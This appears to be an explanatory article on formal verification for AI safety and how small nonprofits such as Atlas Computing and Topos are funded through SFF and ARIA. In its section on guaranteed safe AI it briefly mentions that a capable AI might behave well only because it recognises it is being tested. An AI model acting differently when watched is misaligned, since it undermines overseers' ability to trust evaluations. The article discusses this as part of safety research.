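# Small nonprofits that apply formal verification to AI safety, and who pays for them

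## Formal verification, AI safety and the kinds of money that pay for it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computer system meets its specification, a precise description of what it must do. Alan Turing proved properties of a program in 1949, and engineers have since applied the method to aircraft controllers, compilers and parts of operating systems. But the proofs took so much expert labour that most software never got one. AI systems have begun to do some of that labour, and since 2023 a few small nonprofits have tried to use formal verification to make AI safer. Atlas Computing, founded in October 2023, is the best documented of them. These groups write specifications, build AI tools that turn plain language into specifications, and produce software with machine-checked proofs. Grants, private donors, companies and government contracts pay for the work.

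### Specification and proof

A formal specification defines, in a language with exact rules, what a system must do or must never do. Writing one is harder than it sounds, even for a task as simple as sorting a list, an example also used in the essay *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts numbers and specifies only that the output is in order, meaning that no number is followed by a smaller one. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no numbers to be out of order. The specification must also require that every number occurs in the output as many times as in the input. Requiring only that the same numbers appear in both would let a program drop repeats, returning 1, 3 for the input 3, 1, 3.

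When both conditions are met, a proof can establish what testing can't. For example, a program can sort numbers by inserting them one at a time into an output list, each in its proper place. To prove it correct, one shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list ordered, adds exactly one copy of that number and changes nothing else. The empty list is ordered, so by induction the program is correct for lists of every length, whereas a tester could try only some of them.

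People seldom trust such arguments on paper when the program runs to thousands of lines. Instead, they use a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean or Rocq in which people or AI systems write proofs that a small trusted program, the proof checker, verifies. Confidence in a proof depends almost entirely on this checker. The team that verified the operating-system kernel seL4 estimated, in *seL4*, that an independent checker for their proof would take only a few hundred lines of code. Finding a proof may take years or a very capable AI system, but checking it is mechanical and takes little effort, so nobody needs to trust the person or AI system that found it.

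The checker does not test whether the specification is right. This matters most for autoformalization, the use of AI to translate plain language into formal statements. If someone types "sort this list" and the system produces only the condition that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass with a valid proof. Some published specifications contain errors of this kind.

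### Verified software before the AI safety groups

seL4 is one of two projects that people usually cite as evidence that formal verification works outside the classroom. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that must run with full control of the machine, and has about 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. A team at the Australian research centre NICTA proved that the C code always follows an abstract description of what the kernel does. They first proved that a detailed executable model follows the abstract description, then that the C code follows the model. If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel has no buffer overflows, never follows a null pointer and never hangs in the middle of a call.

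The proofs also uncovered mistakes. The step down to C revealed 160 bugs, of which testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16. The earlier step led to some 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable model, about half of them related to errors in the algorithms or design. Even though specialists wrote the specification, it needed debugging as well as the code.

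The team stated that it had assumed the compiler, assembly code, hardware and start-up code were correct. It declined to call the kernel secure for all purposes, because security depends on the whole system and the people in it.

The other project tested verified software against attackers. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) to find out whether formal methods could make vehicles hard to hack. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the managers' account. A red team of professional penetration testers first had six weeks of access to the unmodified vehicles, their documentation and their source code, and found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The testers could connect to a small quadcopter in flight, make it ignore its operator, crash the operator's computer and fly the quadcopter themselves.

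Researchers then rebuilt much of the quadcopter's software, about 80,000 lines, using languages and tools that rule out whole classes of error. They proved that the software was memory safe, that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message it received would eventually reach the motor controller. The Red Team had another six weeks with full access to the source code and could not break in.

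In the next, harder phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter two computers, one for flight control and one for the mission. They ran seL4 on the mission computer and split it into two partitions. One held the verified security-critical code, including all the code that communicated with the ground station, and the other ran ordinary Linux with an unverified camera application. Boeing engineers did something similar on an optionally piloted helicopter. This time the Red Team received administrator rights inside the Linux partition. They wrecked the camera application, as expected, but in six weeks they could neither break out of the partition nor disrupt the vehicle.

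This is good evidence, better than most security claims have, but it covers a limited threat. Attackers worked remotely, without touching the vehicles, and the programme assumed the hardware was correct. Six weeks without a break-in is a test result, with the usual limits of testing, and the proofs cover only the properties proved. The experiment does support saving effort by verifying only the parts of a system that can contain damage from the rest, as the HACMS teams did. Fisher and colleagues also advise against verifying existing code, because it is easier to develop a program and its proof together than to work out afterwards what old code was meant to do.

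Few teams have copied seL4 because it was so expensive to develop. Published figures for the effort range from 11 to 22 person-years, mostly because they count different things. The team spent about 30 person-months designing, specifying and writing the kernel and about 20 person-years on the proof. Nine of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse, and the other 11 were specific to seL4. The total matches the roughly 22 person-years given in *A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026). *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), by the developers of the LionsOS operating system, gives about 12 person-years of one-off engineering and $350 per line, or roughly $3 million for its count of 8,500 lines. The seL4 team expected a second kernel of the same kind to take 8 person-years, including the proof.

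| Verified system | Code and proof | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| seL4 microkernel | 10,000 lines of code, 480,000 of proof | 13 person-years |
| CompCert C compiler | 42,000 lines together | 3 person-years |
| certiKOS hypervisor | 2,000 lines of code, 18,500 of proof | 1 person-year |
| Quark web browser | 5,500 lines together | half a person-year |

The table gives some of the figures that Fisher and colleagues collected. The figures leave out the reusable tools for seL4 and include proof lines added after the first publication. They are not settled; for example, the essay on cyber resilience puts CompCert's proof at 6 person-years. CompCert took less work than seL4 partly because a compiler, unlike a kernel, has a short specification (the compiled program must behave as the source program does) and splits naturally into separate passes, each with its own proof.

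Changing verified software also costs money. When the seL4 team added a feature that touched less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, re-verifying took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort. Re-verifying after adding a self-contained system call took less than a week. In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis had argued that verification would fail because real software keeps changing. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) cites their critique and a study of seL4 and other large proofs, in which the length of a proof grew with the square of the length of the statement it proved.

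If that pattern carries over to code size, large programs would take too much labour to verify by hand. Linux has about 40 million lines, roughly 4,000 times as many as seL4, so it would need 16 million times the labour, or 128 million person-years starting from the optimistic figure of 8. The essay on cyber resilience applies the same assumption to smaller programs. A program of 100,000 lines would still take 200 person-years if AI made the work ten times faster. The baseline for all these figures comes from one project, so they are useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates.

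### Guaranteed safe AI

In May 2024 seventeen researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, proposed applying this style of assurance to AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that a model may still be dangerous even if its developers, and the outsiders they ask to attack it, find no dangerous behaviour. A capable system might even behave well because it recognises the test. The paper instead proposes "guaranteed safe AI", which means accepting an AI's outputs only with a checkable proof that they meet a safety specification relative to a model of the world.

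The scheme has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description used to predict what would happen if the AI produced a given output. The safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier checks that the AI, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, and issues a certificate that others can audit. The AI can remain a black box, because nothing it proposes takes effect until the verifier approves it.

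How much the world model has to contain depends on the task. One of the paper's examples is translating a program from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. The specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain kinds of vulnerability, so the world model is little more than the permitted inputs and a description of what an attacker can do. Another example is a machine that synthesises DNA and must reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen. Its world model has to relate molecular structure to disease, which biologists cannot do in general.

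Guarantees can be partial. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative assurance, to 10, a proof short enough for a person to read. Ordinary testing ranks near the bottom, and they count only levels 8 and above as strong. Level 9 is a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and a full proof is the case where that limit is zero. Because writing such proofs takes rare skills, they expect AI to do most of it. In the training loop they sketch, one model translates mathematical and computing texts into formal statements and another tries to prove them. A translation counts as correct if the prover succeeds and the result is useful for proving other things, as the original statement was. The usefulness test matters because the deficient sorting specification would easily pass the proof stage.

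The main objection is that a proof of this kind holds only relative to the model and the specification. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, said "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough, and he would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong. Verified software has already had a mild version of this problem. When researchers tested C compilers with random programs, they also found bugs in the verified compiler CompCert, in a front end that the proof did not cover and in its model of the hardware. Six CPU-years of testing found no wrong-code errors in the proved part.

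Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection and gave several answers. The model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the uncertainty grows. In their example, the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, so a policy proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in a thousand, that bound is about 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000, which helps to explain why they also suggest deploying a system for short periods and verifying it again. They add that monitors should compare the model's predictions with events and switch to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. They also argue that the objection applies to every safety method, since all of them rest on beliefs about the world, and with a world model those beliefs are at least written down.

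Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, expanded on this in her reply, *in response to critiques of guaranteed safe ai*. She argued that a model need not be exact as long as it errs on the safe side. For example, a model that claims only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. She said the approach suits electrical grids, supply chains and software, but conceded that it does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. A critic who had attended the workshop where the paper took shape replied that this was his objection to the whole programme. He said its advocates used closed, well-understood domains to show that it was feasible, but the dangers of general AI to show that it was important.

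That criticism seems right about the grand version. The reply that every method rests on assumptions is true, but it does not show that work on a formal world model improves safety more than the same effort elsewhere. The objection is much weaker for software, where the rules of the programming language supply most of the model and where seL4 and HACMS provide a track record, but it still applies to the specification. Ammann has since become director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that funds this approach until the end of 2027. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann acknowledges that as machines do more of the proof search, more trust rests on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people have to audit carefully.

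### Small nonprofits and their money

The software that serves as precedent here came from large institutions, not small nonprofits. The Australian government paid for NICTA, CompCert came out of the French research institute INRIA, and DARPA's programme drew on companies such as Boeing and Rockwell Collins as well as the University of Minnesota. If AI reduces the labour enough, a handful of people could attempt work that once needed institutions of that size. They would still need salaries for as long as the work takes, and their funding varies considerably in form.

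A one-year grant is a gift for a stated purpose, and a recipient who wants more money after about twelve months has to apply again. Funders usually attach light conditions, often only a report at the end, and many publish the recipient and the amount.

A donor-advised fund is an account held by a charity, which makes grants from it on a donor's advice. A grant may be a single gift with few conditions and no promise of another. Outsiders can often see which charity made the grant but not which donor advised it.

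A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and spends money on behalf of a smaller project, usually for a fee, for as long as both sides agree. The project has to follow the sponsor's rules, and the sponsor's accounts tend not to show the project's income and spending separately.

A milestone contract pays agreed sums as the contractor delivers agreed pieces of work, and it can run for several years. A missed or cancelled milestone can stop the payments. Public agencies normally announce who holds these contracts.

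These differences affect runway, the number of months an organisation can keep spending at its current rate with the money it holds. A three-year contract that pays on delivery may leave an organisation with less in the bank than a one-year grant paid in advance.

"Small nonprofits" here means independent organisations that have few staff, no large endowment and no product whose sales could support them, and that devote a substantial part of their work to formal methods for AI safety. The main ones are Atlas Computing, Topos, the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) and the Beneficial AI Foundation. Universities and companies are their partners, competitors and sometimes funders, but losing a grant doesn't threaten a university's or company's existence as it can a small nonprofit's. Universities do much of the underlying research, but a professor who loses a grant usually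 keeps their job, and the university goes on teaching. Companies can raise money by selling products or shares.

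## The first groups and their first grants, 2023 to 2024

Evan Miyazono founded Atlas Computing in October 2023. He had worked closely with David "davidad" Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, at Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin data-storage network. Dalrymple had been developing a plan he called the Open Agency Architecture, which had the same basic structure as guaranteed safe AI, with a checker between the AI system and the world. By 2024 he was running this plan at ARIA under the name Safeguarded AI.

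Atlas started very small, with Miyazono as chief executive, Daniel Windham leading the software work, and no office. Dalrymple did not work for Atlas, and ARIA had given it no money. Dalrymple's programme would study basic questions about models and proofs, using systems such as the UK's electricity grid as test cases. Atlas would build prototypes with existing technology, look for people who wanted them, and work out how such tools should look to users. Miyazono hoped that a government department already using a simple tool of this kind would be quicker to adopt the results of Dalrymple's programme.

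By April 2024 Atlas had raised nearly $1 million, mostly from Protocol Labs and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which advises wealthy donors on grants. In *Atlas Computing updates*, Miyazono (2024) told supporters in February that $800,000 in early grants from SFF was on its way and that the Banyan Collective had contributed $15,000. SFF money therefore made up roughly four-fifths of the total, leaving less than $190,000 from Protocol Labs and everyone else. Protocol Labs was still important as a first donor that knew Miyazono.

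### The first strategy

Atlas's first strategy was to show that AI products with quantitative safety guarantees were easy and rewarding to build. It predicted that researchers would then work on them instead of on riskier general capabilities. Miyazono argued that an AI system can have such guarantees within a narrow domain, as bridges and aircraft parts do. Later projects could fill the gaps between domains, so nobody would have to solve all of AI alignment at once. Atlas wanted tools that were "asymmetrically defensive", meaning that they help a system's defenders more than its attackers.

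Atlas Computing chose software as its main domain. *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification*, its two-page paper for policymakers, begins with the danger that AI will help attackers faster than defenders. A model that can write a patch can probably write an exploit for the same flaw, and the attacker can use the exploit while the defender is still installing the patch. Atlas proposed tools that would turn plain language into specifications, help people compare specifications and find the cases they miss, write programs from them, and prove that the programs meet them. When a component changed, an engineer could keep the specification and have the tools generate a new program.

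In the other domain, biochemistry, Atlas wanted to organise a contest to predict whether substances are toxic, modelled on CASP, the long-running contest to predict protein structures. A list of measurable effects on the body would serve as a specification language for physical things. Miyazono pitched the idea to Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organisations, temporary teams built around one technical goal. By February 2024 the contest was on hold for at least another month or two.

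Atlas's main goals for 2024 were mostly about persuading people. Miyazono wanted to hold a conference for 200 people, convince at least one government official to train more researchers in AI and formal verification, and convince NIST, the US standards agency, that provable safety belonged among its approaches to AI. He also wanted money and a leader for the toxicity contest. He had found supporters at Amazon's cloud business, the National Security Agency and DARPA, among others, and they seemed to share the problem of too few trained people. The focus on persuasion made sense for two people who had about a year of money and could not have written the tools themselves, but it also meant that outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the year had gone well.

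The weakest step in the argument is the claim that good narrow tools would draw effort away from general AI. The tools Atlas wanted need a model that can read plain language, write code and find proofs, and developers get such models by improving general capabilities. Success could therefore give AI companies another reason to build stronger general models. Software with fewer vulnerabilities would be worth having even if no AI laboratory changed its plans, but better cybersecurity is a smaller benefit than reducing the danger from AI as a whole.

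The two-page paper also made the precedents look better than they were. It described DARPA's red team as having physical access to the aircraft, but the team worked remotely. It put the cost of verified code at about twice that of unverified code, based on one project. The seL4 proof took at least four times as much labour as the kernel itself.

Miyazono and Windham set up Atlas as a nonprofit because they wanted anyone who followed good safety practice to be able to use its designs. They were willing to help start companies, but Atlas itself would give away its product research and depend on donors.

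### How the S-process divides money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects and evaluates applications, and donors then decide where to give. The largest donor by far has been Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The mathematician Andrew Critch established SFF with Tallinn's support. It started in 2019 with about $2 million from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Critch had co-founded and that Tallinn funded.

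SFF calls its method the S-process, short for "simulation process". As the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained it, a round works like this:

1. Each adviser, or "recommender", states for every applicant how much value a further dollar would have. The value normally falls as the grant grows, because a group meets its most urgent needs first.
2. The funder does the same for the advisers, stating how much value there is in letting each of them direct a further dollar.
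3. A program simulates the giving. The advisers take turns, and on each turn the money goes to the applicant for whom that adviser puts the highest value on the next dollar.
4. The advisers discuss the result, change their valuations and run the simulation again, until their last meeting.
5. The funder adjusts the final amounts and may also make grants that the process did not recommend.

Suppose a funder has $400,000 to divide between a verification group and a policy group in steps of $100,000. The funder trusts two advisers, Ana and Ben, equally. For each group, Ana and Ben rate the value of each successive $100,000 out of ten.

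| Adviser and applicant | First $100,000 | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, verification group | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Ana, policy group | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben, verification group | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben, policy group | 10 | 9 | 9 | 8 |

Ana goes first and gives $100,000 to the verification group, which she rates at 10 against 6 for the policy group. Ben gives $100,000 to the policy group. Ana rates a second $100,000 at 8 for the verification group and 5 for the policy group, so she gives to the verification group again. Ben gives the last $100,000 to the policy group. Each group ends up with $200,000.

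If the ratings had been averaged, the policy group would have received all the money, because its four steps average 8, 7, 6.5 and 5.5, while the verification group's first $100,000 averages 5. SFF designed the process to favour applicants that at least one adviser is excited about over applicants that everyone mildly likes. That suits a field like formal verification for AI safety, where most advisers may see little value and one may see a lot. The split also depends on how much the funder trusts each adviser. If the funder gave Ben three turns for each of Ana's, the verification group would get $100,000 and the policy group $300,000.

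In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) changed its method in two ways, described in its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). It divided twelve advisers into a main track of six and two specialised tracks, "fairness" and "freedom", of three each. It also added a simulated adviser whose valuations were the average of the other advisers'. This gave a little weight to broad agreement, as the simulated adviser accounted for $1.69 million of the $19.01 million recommended in the round.

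### Money before the round and money with conditions

S-process rounds happen once or twice a year, which is too slow for a new group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) therefore gives some volunteers their own budgets, from which they can make "speculation grants" at any time. According to SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement*, the volunteers have about $4 million between them and decide individually. Each volunteer's budget later grows or shrinks depending on how highly the groups they chose are valued in the S-process.

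Speculation grants that a group has already received count toward the amount the advisers recommend. If the verification group in the example had already received $50,000, it would get the remaining $150,000 of its $200,000. If it had received $300,000, it would keep that and get nothing more. A speculation grant is also the only way to guarantee that the advisers will consider an applicant, a rule that the Survival and Flourishing Fund still applied in 2026. Many speculation grants in the 2024 round were only $10,000 or $20,000, so they did little more than guarantee that consideration.

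Atlas's speculation grants were much larger. Volunteers gave it $795,000, about a seventh of the speculation money that went to applicants in the 2024 round. Only the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm received more. When the advisers considered Atlas later that year, they recommended $184,000, of which $167,000 came from the main track's advisers and $17,000 from the simulated average adviser. Atlas kept the $795,000 and received nothing further.

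The advisers may have thought the volunteers had paid too much, but the figure does not prove they thought poorly of Atlas. A recommendation depends on what else the advisers could do with the money, and a two-person group that already had most of a million dollars may not have seemed to need more. Either way, a few volunteers acting on their own judgement made Atlas's first year possible. If Atlas had had to wait for the panel, and the panel had valued it the same way, it would have started with less than a quarter of the money.

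In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) added a third kind of support, the matching pledge. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* defines it as a funder's promise to match outside donations at some rate, for example two to one, up to a limit. The *SFF-2026 S-Process Grant Round Application Announcement* lists among its aims a more diverse set of donors and more independence for the groups that SFF supports. At a two-to-one rate, a group with a $400,000 pledge must first raise $200,000 from outside donors to collect all of it.

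### What the groups received

Three of the four main nonprofits have received money through SFF, while the Beneficial AI Foundation does not appear in any SFF round. The Topos Institute, a mathematics institute, builds modelling tools from category theory, the study of how structures fit together. In 2024 it was helping Atlas define a first set of research problems in AI-assisted formal methods. ALTER is an Israeli nonprofit that works on several long-term risks.

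| SFF round | Topos | ALTER | Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | $1,795,000 over four rounds | $400,000 | not yet founded |
| 2023, first half | $69,000 | none | not yet founded |
| 2023, second half | $70,000 | $339,900 | none |
| 2024 | $613,000 | $40,000 | $795,000 |
| 2025 | $200,000, and a pledge of up to $20,000 | $60,000, and a pledge of up to $22,000 | none |
| 2026 | $225,000, and a pledge of up to $418,000 | none | $2,776,000 |

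Most of these figures come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants table, which is incomplete and sometimes misleading. It has no 2024 row for Atlas or ALTER, so Atlas appears to have first received SFF money in 2026. The 2024 sums for both groups are speculation grants, and the advisers recommended less than each had already received ($10,000 in ALTER's case). The table lists $23,000 for ALTER in the second half of 2023, but that was only the last instalment of $339,900 from Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that Tallinn also funded and that SFF included in its announcement that year. The table lists $4,000 for Topos in the same round, although a speculation grant of $70,000 had already replaced that recommendation.

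Nearly all the grants were for general support, which the groups could spend as they liked, so the sums are a poor measure of what donors paid for formal methods. Topos did a good deal of mathematics with no direct link to AI safety, and ALTER also worked on policy. One exception to general support was the $300,000 that Topos received in 2024 to develop CatColab, its software for building models collaboratively. That grant and another $100,000 to Topos came from SFF's Initiative Committee, which chooses recipients without taking applications. The two grants totaled almost twice the $213,000 that Topos won in the 2024 S-process.

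SFF did not renew grants in the usual sense, because every round started from new valuations. Topos came closest to a steady income, receiving money every year from 2020 to 2026, but the amounts were hard to predict. It received $653,000 in the second half of 2022 and $69,000 in the next round, a fall of almost 90%, even though SFF's total rose from $10 million to $21 million. The published results don't explain the fall. Different advisers may have sat on the panel, Topos may have asked for less, or the money it already had may have made additional funding seem less useful.

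ALTER's grants fell from $400,000 in 2022 to $60,000 in 2025 and stopped in 2026. Atlas received nothing in 2025, then $2,776,000 in 2026, about three and a half times its first grants. Of that, $2,049,000 came from Tallinn and $727,000 from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. A two-person group could not have planned its spending around a similar SFF grant each year.

SFF also began to fund formal verification outside these groups. In 2026 its donors gave $207,000 to research led by James Payor on the foundations of formal verification. They also gave $35,000, and pledged up to $40,000 more, to a Stanford project on using Lean for safe AI.

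Atlas Computing names Metagov, a nonprofit that works on the governance of online communities, as its fiscal host, and Metagov received Atlas's 2024 grants from SFF on its behalf. In 2026 the receiving charity was Convergent Research, which Miyazono had approached in 2024 about the toxicity contest.

### A small circle of people

The first supporters of this work had many links with one another. Miyazono's former employer was among his first donors, and his former colleague Dalrymple ran the public programme that Atlas hoped to complement. Topos and Atlas worked together, and Tallinn funded both. Critch, who established SFF and co-developed the S-process, studies "boundary theory". It tries to define formally where one agent ends and its surroundings begin, so that a safety specification could forbid crossing that boundary. Atlas was organising small workshops on the same idea. The blogger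 Scott Alexander's programme, ACX Grants, contributed $40,000 to one of them, and later in 2024 Alexander sat on the main track that considered Atlas.

The wider guaranteed safe AI group had similar ties. In 2023 the S-process recommended $223,000 for Max Tegmark's research group at MIT, which Tallinn had already decided to give $1 million. Tegmark co-authored the guaranteed safe AI paper and leads the Future of Life Institute, which he and Tallinn founded with others. The institute was the second funder in that round.

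In the S-process, advisers declare their conflicts of interest at the start of a round. Anyone with a conflict can answer questions about a group but cannot direct money to it. The rule is useful but limited, because another adviser who likes the group can still fund it. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), the main track's advisers that year included Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who run the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The same round produced a matching pledge of up to $1,607,000 for their institute, which, under the rule, someone else must have recommended.

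None of this is evidence that anyone got a grant as a favour. Few people understand both formal verification and AI safety, and in 2023 most of them had probably met. Advisers who didn't know the applicants would have understood the work less well. The results also don't look like favouritism. The advisers valued Atlas at less than a quarter of what it had already received, and in 2023 they valued Topos at $4,000.

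The links make a grant weaker evidence of quality than it seems. In 2024 all of the $213,000 that the S-process recommended for Topos came from the freedom track. The six main-track advisers, the fairness track and the simulated average adviser all recommended nothing for it. At most three people were behind the recommendation, and two of them, Nell Watson and Zvi Mowshowitz, returned to the same track in 2025. It was reasonable to conclude from Topos's 2025 grant that someone still liked its work, but not that new judges had examined the work and agreed.

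The other risk is that Tallinn could change his mind. All the money the table shows going to these groups up to 2025 came from him, except for $144,000 that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb gave to Topos in 2020. If Tallinn's priorities had moved away from formal methods, Topos, ALTER and Atlas would all have lost a major source of money at about the same time, however well each was doing. Moskovitz reduced that risk for two of them in 2026, when he supplied about a quarter of Atlas's grant and almost all of the money Topos received without conditions. However, he gave through the same round as Tallinn, after a single application process.

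## ARIA's research contracts with small groups, 2024 to 2025

From mid-2024 some of these groups could also earn money from ARIA, a funder that did not depend on Jaan Tallinn. Parliament created ARIA to pay for research that would probably not happen otherwise. ARIA gave £59m to its Safeguarded AI programme, which originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", a working version of the guaranteed safe AI scheme. Theory teams would define the languages for writing models, specifications and proofs, and tooling teams would turn those languages into software. Other teams would study how society should set the specifications or try the results on real problems, such as running an electricity grid. A machine-learning track, worth £18m to one nonprofit, was to train the AI systems, but ARIA cancelled it in late 2025.

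Unlike most SFF grants, an ARIA contract pays for a named piece of work, and ARIA can stop paying.

### The terms of a contract

In February 2025, ARIA put out a call for three to six tooling teams, with £14.2m to divide among them. Some teams would have 27 months to build the back end, the software that stores models and checks proofs. Others would have 30 months to design the interfaces through which people use it. Divided equally, the money came to between £2.4m and £4.7m a team, or roughly £80,000 to £175,000 a month. Even £2.4m is more than Topos had received from SFF in five years.

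Innovate UK Business Connect, which advertised the call, listed individuals, universities, charities, companies of any size and public research bodies as eligible. ARIA would pay up to 100% of a project's costs, which matters to a group with no reserves. The UK research councils normally pay 80% of the full cost of a university project, and the university covers the rest.

The application was four pages for one kind of work or seven for both. ARIA planned to answer within a month of the April deadline and to sign contracts within eight weeks after that. For most applicants, more than half of the costs and staff time had to be in the UK, which put nonprofits in California or Israel at a disadvantage. ARIA could make an exception for a foreign team, for example one that supplied a small but essential component with no comparable British alternative.

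The programme director chose the teams after reading reviews from inside and outside ARIA, and anyone with a conflict of interest had to withdraw from the decision. ARIA told applicants that it expected proposals to be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. As in the S-process, one person's strong support can be enough for a proposal to be funded, but at ARIA the director's support counts most.

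Each team drafted quarterly milestones and then agreed on them with ARIA's staff. Every quarter it had to report its progress and actual costs, with longer reports for a few important milestones. ARIA could redirect or end a project that missed milestones. Teams also had to work with one another, because no single team would build the whole system.

ARIA required open results from its theory teams as well as its tooling teams. Software had to carry both the MIT and Apache 2 licences, so that users could choose either, and other work had to carry a Creative Commons licence that asks only for credit. Teams that took out patents had to promise not to use them aggressively. The reason was partly political. ARIA hoped that many countries and companies would one day use the tools to check claims about one another's AI systems, and they would be more likely to trust tools they could inspect. Under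 these terms, a small group can't support itself by selling licences to what it made, and a larger company could take the code and offer the same service.

The most important term for runway was the "go/no-go" decision after 12 months. ARIA awarded money for the whole period, but at that point it would continue, redirect or close each project. It would judge back-end teams on how well they had worked out what the theorists' languages required. Interface teams would have to identify, design and test a small set of interfaces. For a team that spent its money evenly over the 27-month schedule, 56% of the award depended on the decision. ARIA also expected some winners to hire staff after they had won, so a small group could take on people for a project of more than two years with only one year of money it could count on.

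### Who won the theory contracts

ARIA's list of theory teams has 22 projects. Universities lead 16 of them, including one in Pisa and two in Tallinn, so teams outside the UK were eligible. Individuals and small organisations hold the other six.

| Team | Kind of organisation | Subject | Status, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topos Research UK | British nonprofit company, now a charity | Mathematical theory of systems | Active |
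| ALTER | Israeli nonprofit | Learning theory for AI safety | Closed |
| Glasgow Lab for AI Verification | Not given by ARIA | Programming based on category theory | Closed |
| Hashberg Ltd | Company | Faster calculations for verifying neural networks | Closed |
| David Corfield | Independent researcher | Philosophy of applied category theory | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent researcher | Specification languages | Active |

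The list has no amounts. The University of Oxford published figures for its own three projects, which received £682,000, £234,000 and £85,000. These awards differ by a factor of eight, so they are a poor basis for estimating the total or what ALTER or Topos received. But they show that a theory contract could be worth less than one SFF grant, and all three were far smaller than the average tooling contract.

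The Topos Institute, a California nonprofit, and Topos Research UK, which holds the ARIA contract, are legally independent, according to Topos Institute's *Legal information*. Companies House's *Company Overview for TOPOS RESEARCH UK (15823588)* lists the UK organisation as a private company limited by guarantee, which has no shares and whose members promise a fixed sum, usually tiny, if it fails. *Legal information* calls it a "non-profit PLC", but a PLC is a public company with shares. Topos Research UK is also exempt from putting "Limited" in its name, which the law allows only if a company's articles forbid dividends.

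Topos Research UK was formed on 8 July 2024, six weeks after the theory call closed. Topos may have created it partly to hold ARIA money, since ARIA prefers work in the UK, but the dates alone don't prove that. It became a charity on 26 January 2026, according to the Charity Commission's *Governance TOPOS RESEARCH UK*. The Commission's *Trustees TOPOS RESEARCH UK* lists Brendan Fong, a co-founder of the American institute, as one of three trustees. Despite the shared founder, neither organisation can automatically use the other's money.

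The American institute probably had substantial government funding. It has published "single audits" for the 2023 and 2024 financial years, which US rules required of nonprofits that spent at least $750,000 of federal money in a year. Topos therefore looks less dependent on Tallinn than you would guess from its row in SFF's table.

The Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) is harder to classify because ARIA lists it without a university, though its name sounds like that of a university lab.

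### Topos: models made of parts

The theory teams' task was to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, could write models, specifications and proofs. Engineers use differential equations to model continuous change, and computer scientists use other notations for step-by-step processes, but a real system such as a power grid involves both. ARIA wanted a common foundation on which modellers could express and combine the many existing modelling languages, and it bet mainly on category theory, in which Topos specialises.

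CatColab, the Topos software that SFF supported in 2024, gives an idea of how this works in practice. It runs in a web browser, and several people can edit a model at once. ARIA's listed contract with Topos is for theory, not CatColab, but Ammann includes the software in the programme's reading list.

A user first chooses a modelling language. Someone studying an epidemic might choose Petri nets, which describe processes that use up some things and produce others. The user adds three groups of people (susceptible, infected and recovered) and two processes. Infection turns one susceptible and one infected person into two infected people, and recovery turns one infected person into one recovered person. The software can then draw the network or simulate the epidemic.

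The software checks that the model is well formed, meaning that every process connects things that exist and that the language allows it to connect, but it can't check that the model matches reality. If recovered people can catch the disease again and the user forgets to include this, the model will still pass, just as the careless sorting specification passed the proof checker.

Now suppose a colleague has a separate model of vaccination, in which susceptible people become vaccinated. To combine the two models, the modellers state that "susceptible" means the same group in both and join the models there. Category theorists call the result a colimit. It contains both models, merges only the parts the modellers said were the same, and adds nothing else. ARIA's tooling call included fast code for computing a more elaborate version of this operation.

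Some properties of the two models still hold when the models are combined. No process in either model creates or destroys people, so the total population stays constant in the combined model too. Other properties, such as an outbreak dying out, can be lost. Suppose the number of cases halves every week in each of two towns, so both outbreaks die out. Then people start to travel between the towns, and each town gains extra cases equal to 0.3 times the other town's cases the week before. If both start with 100 cases, they each have 80 the next week and 64 the week after, so the outbreaks still die out. If travel adds 0.6 times the other town's cases instead, they each have 110, then 121, and the numbers keep growing.

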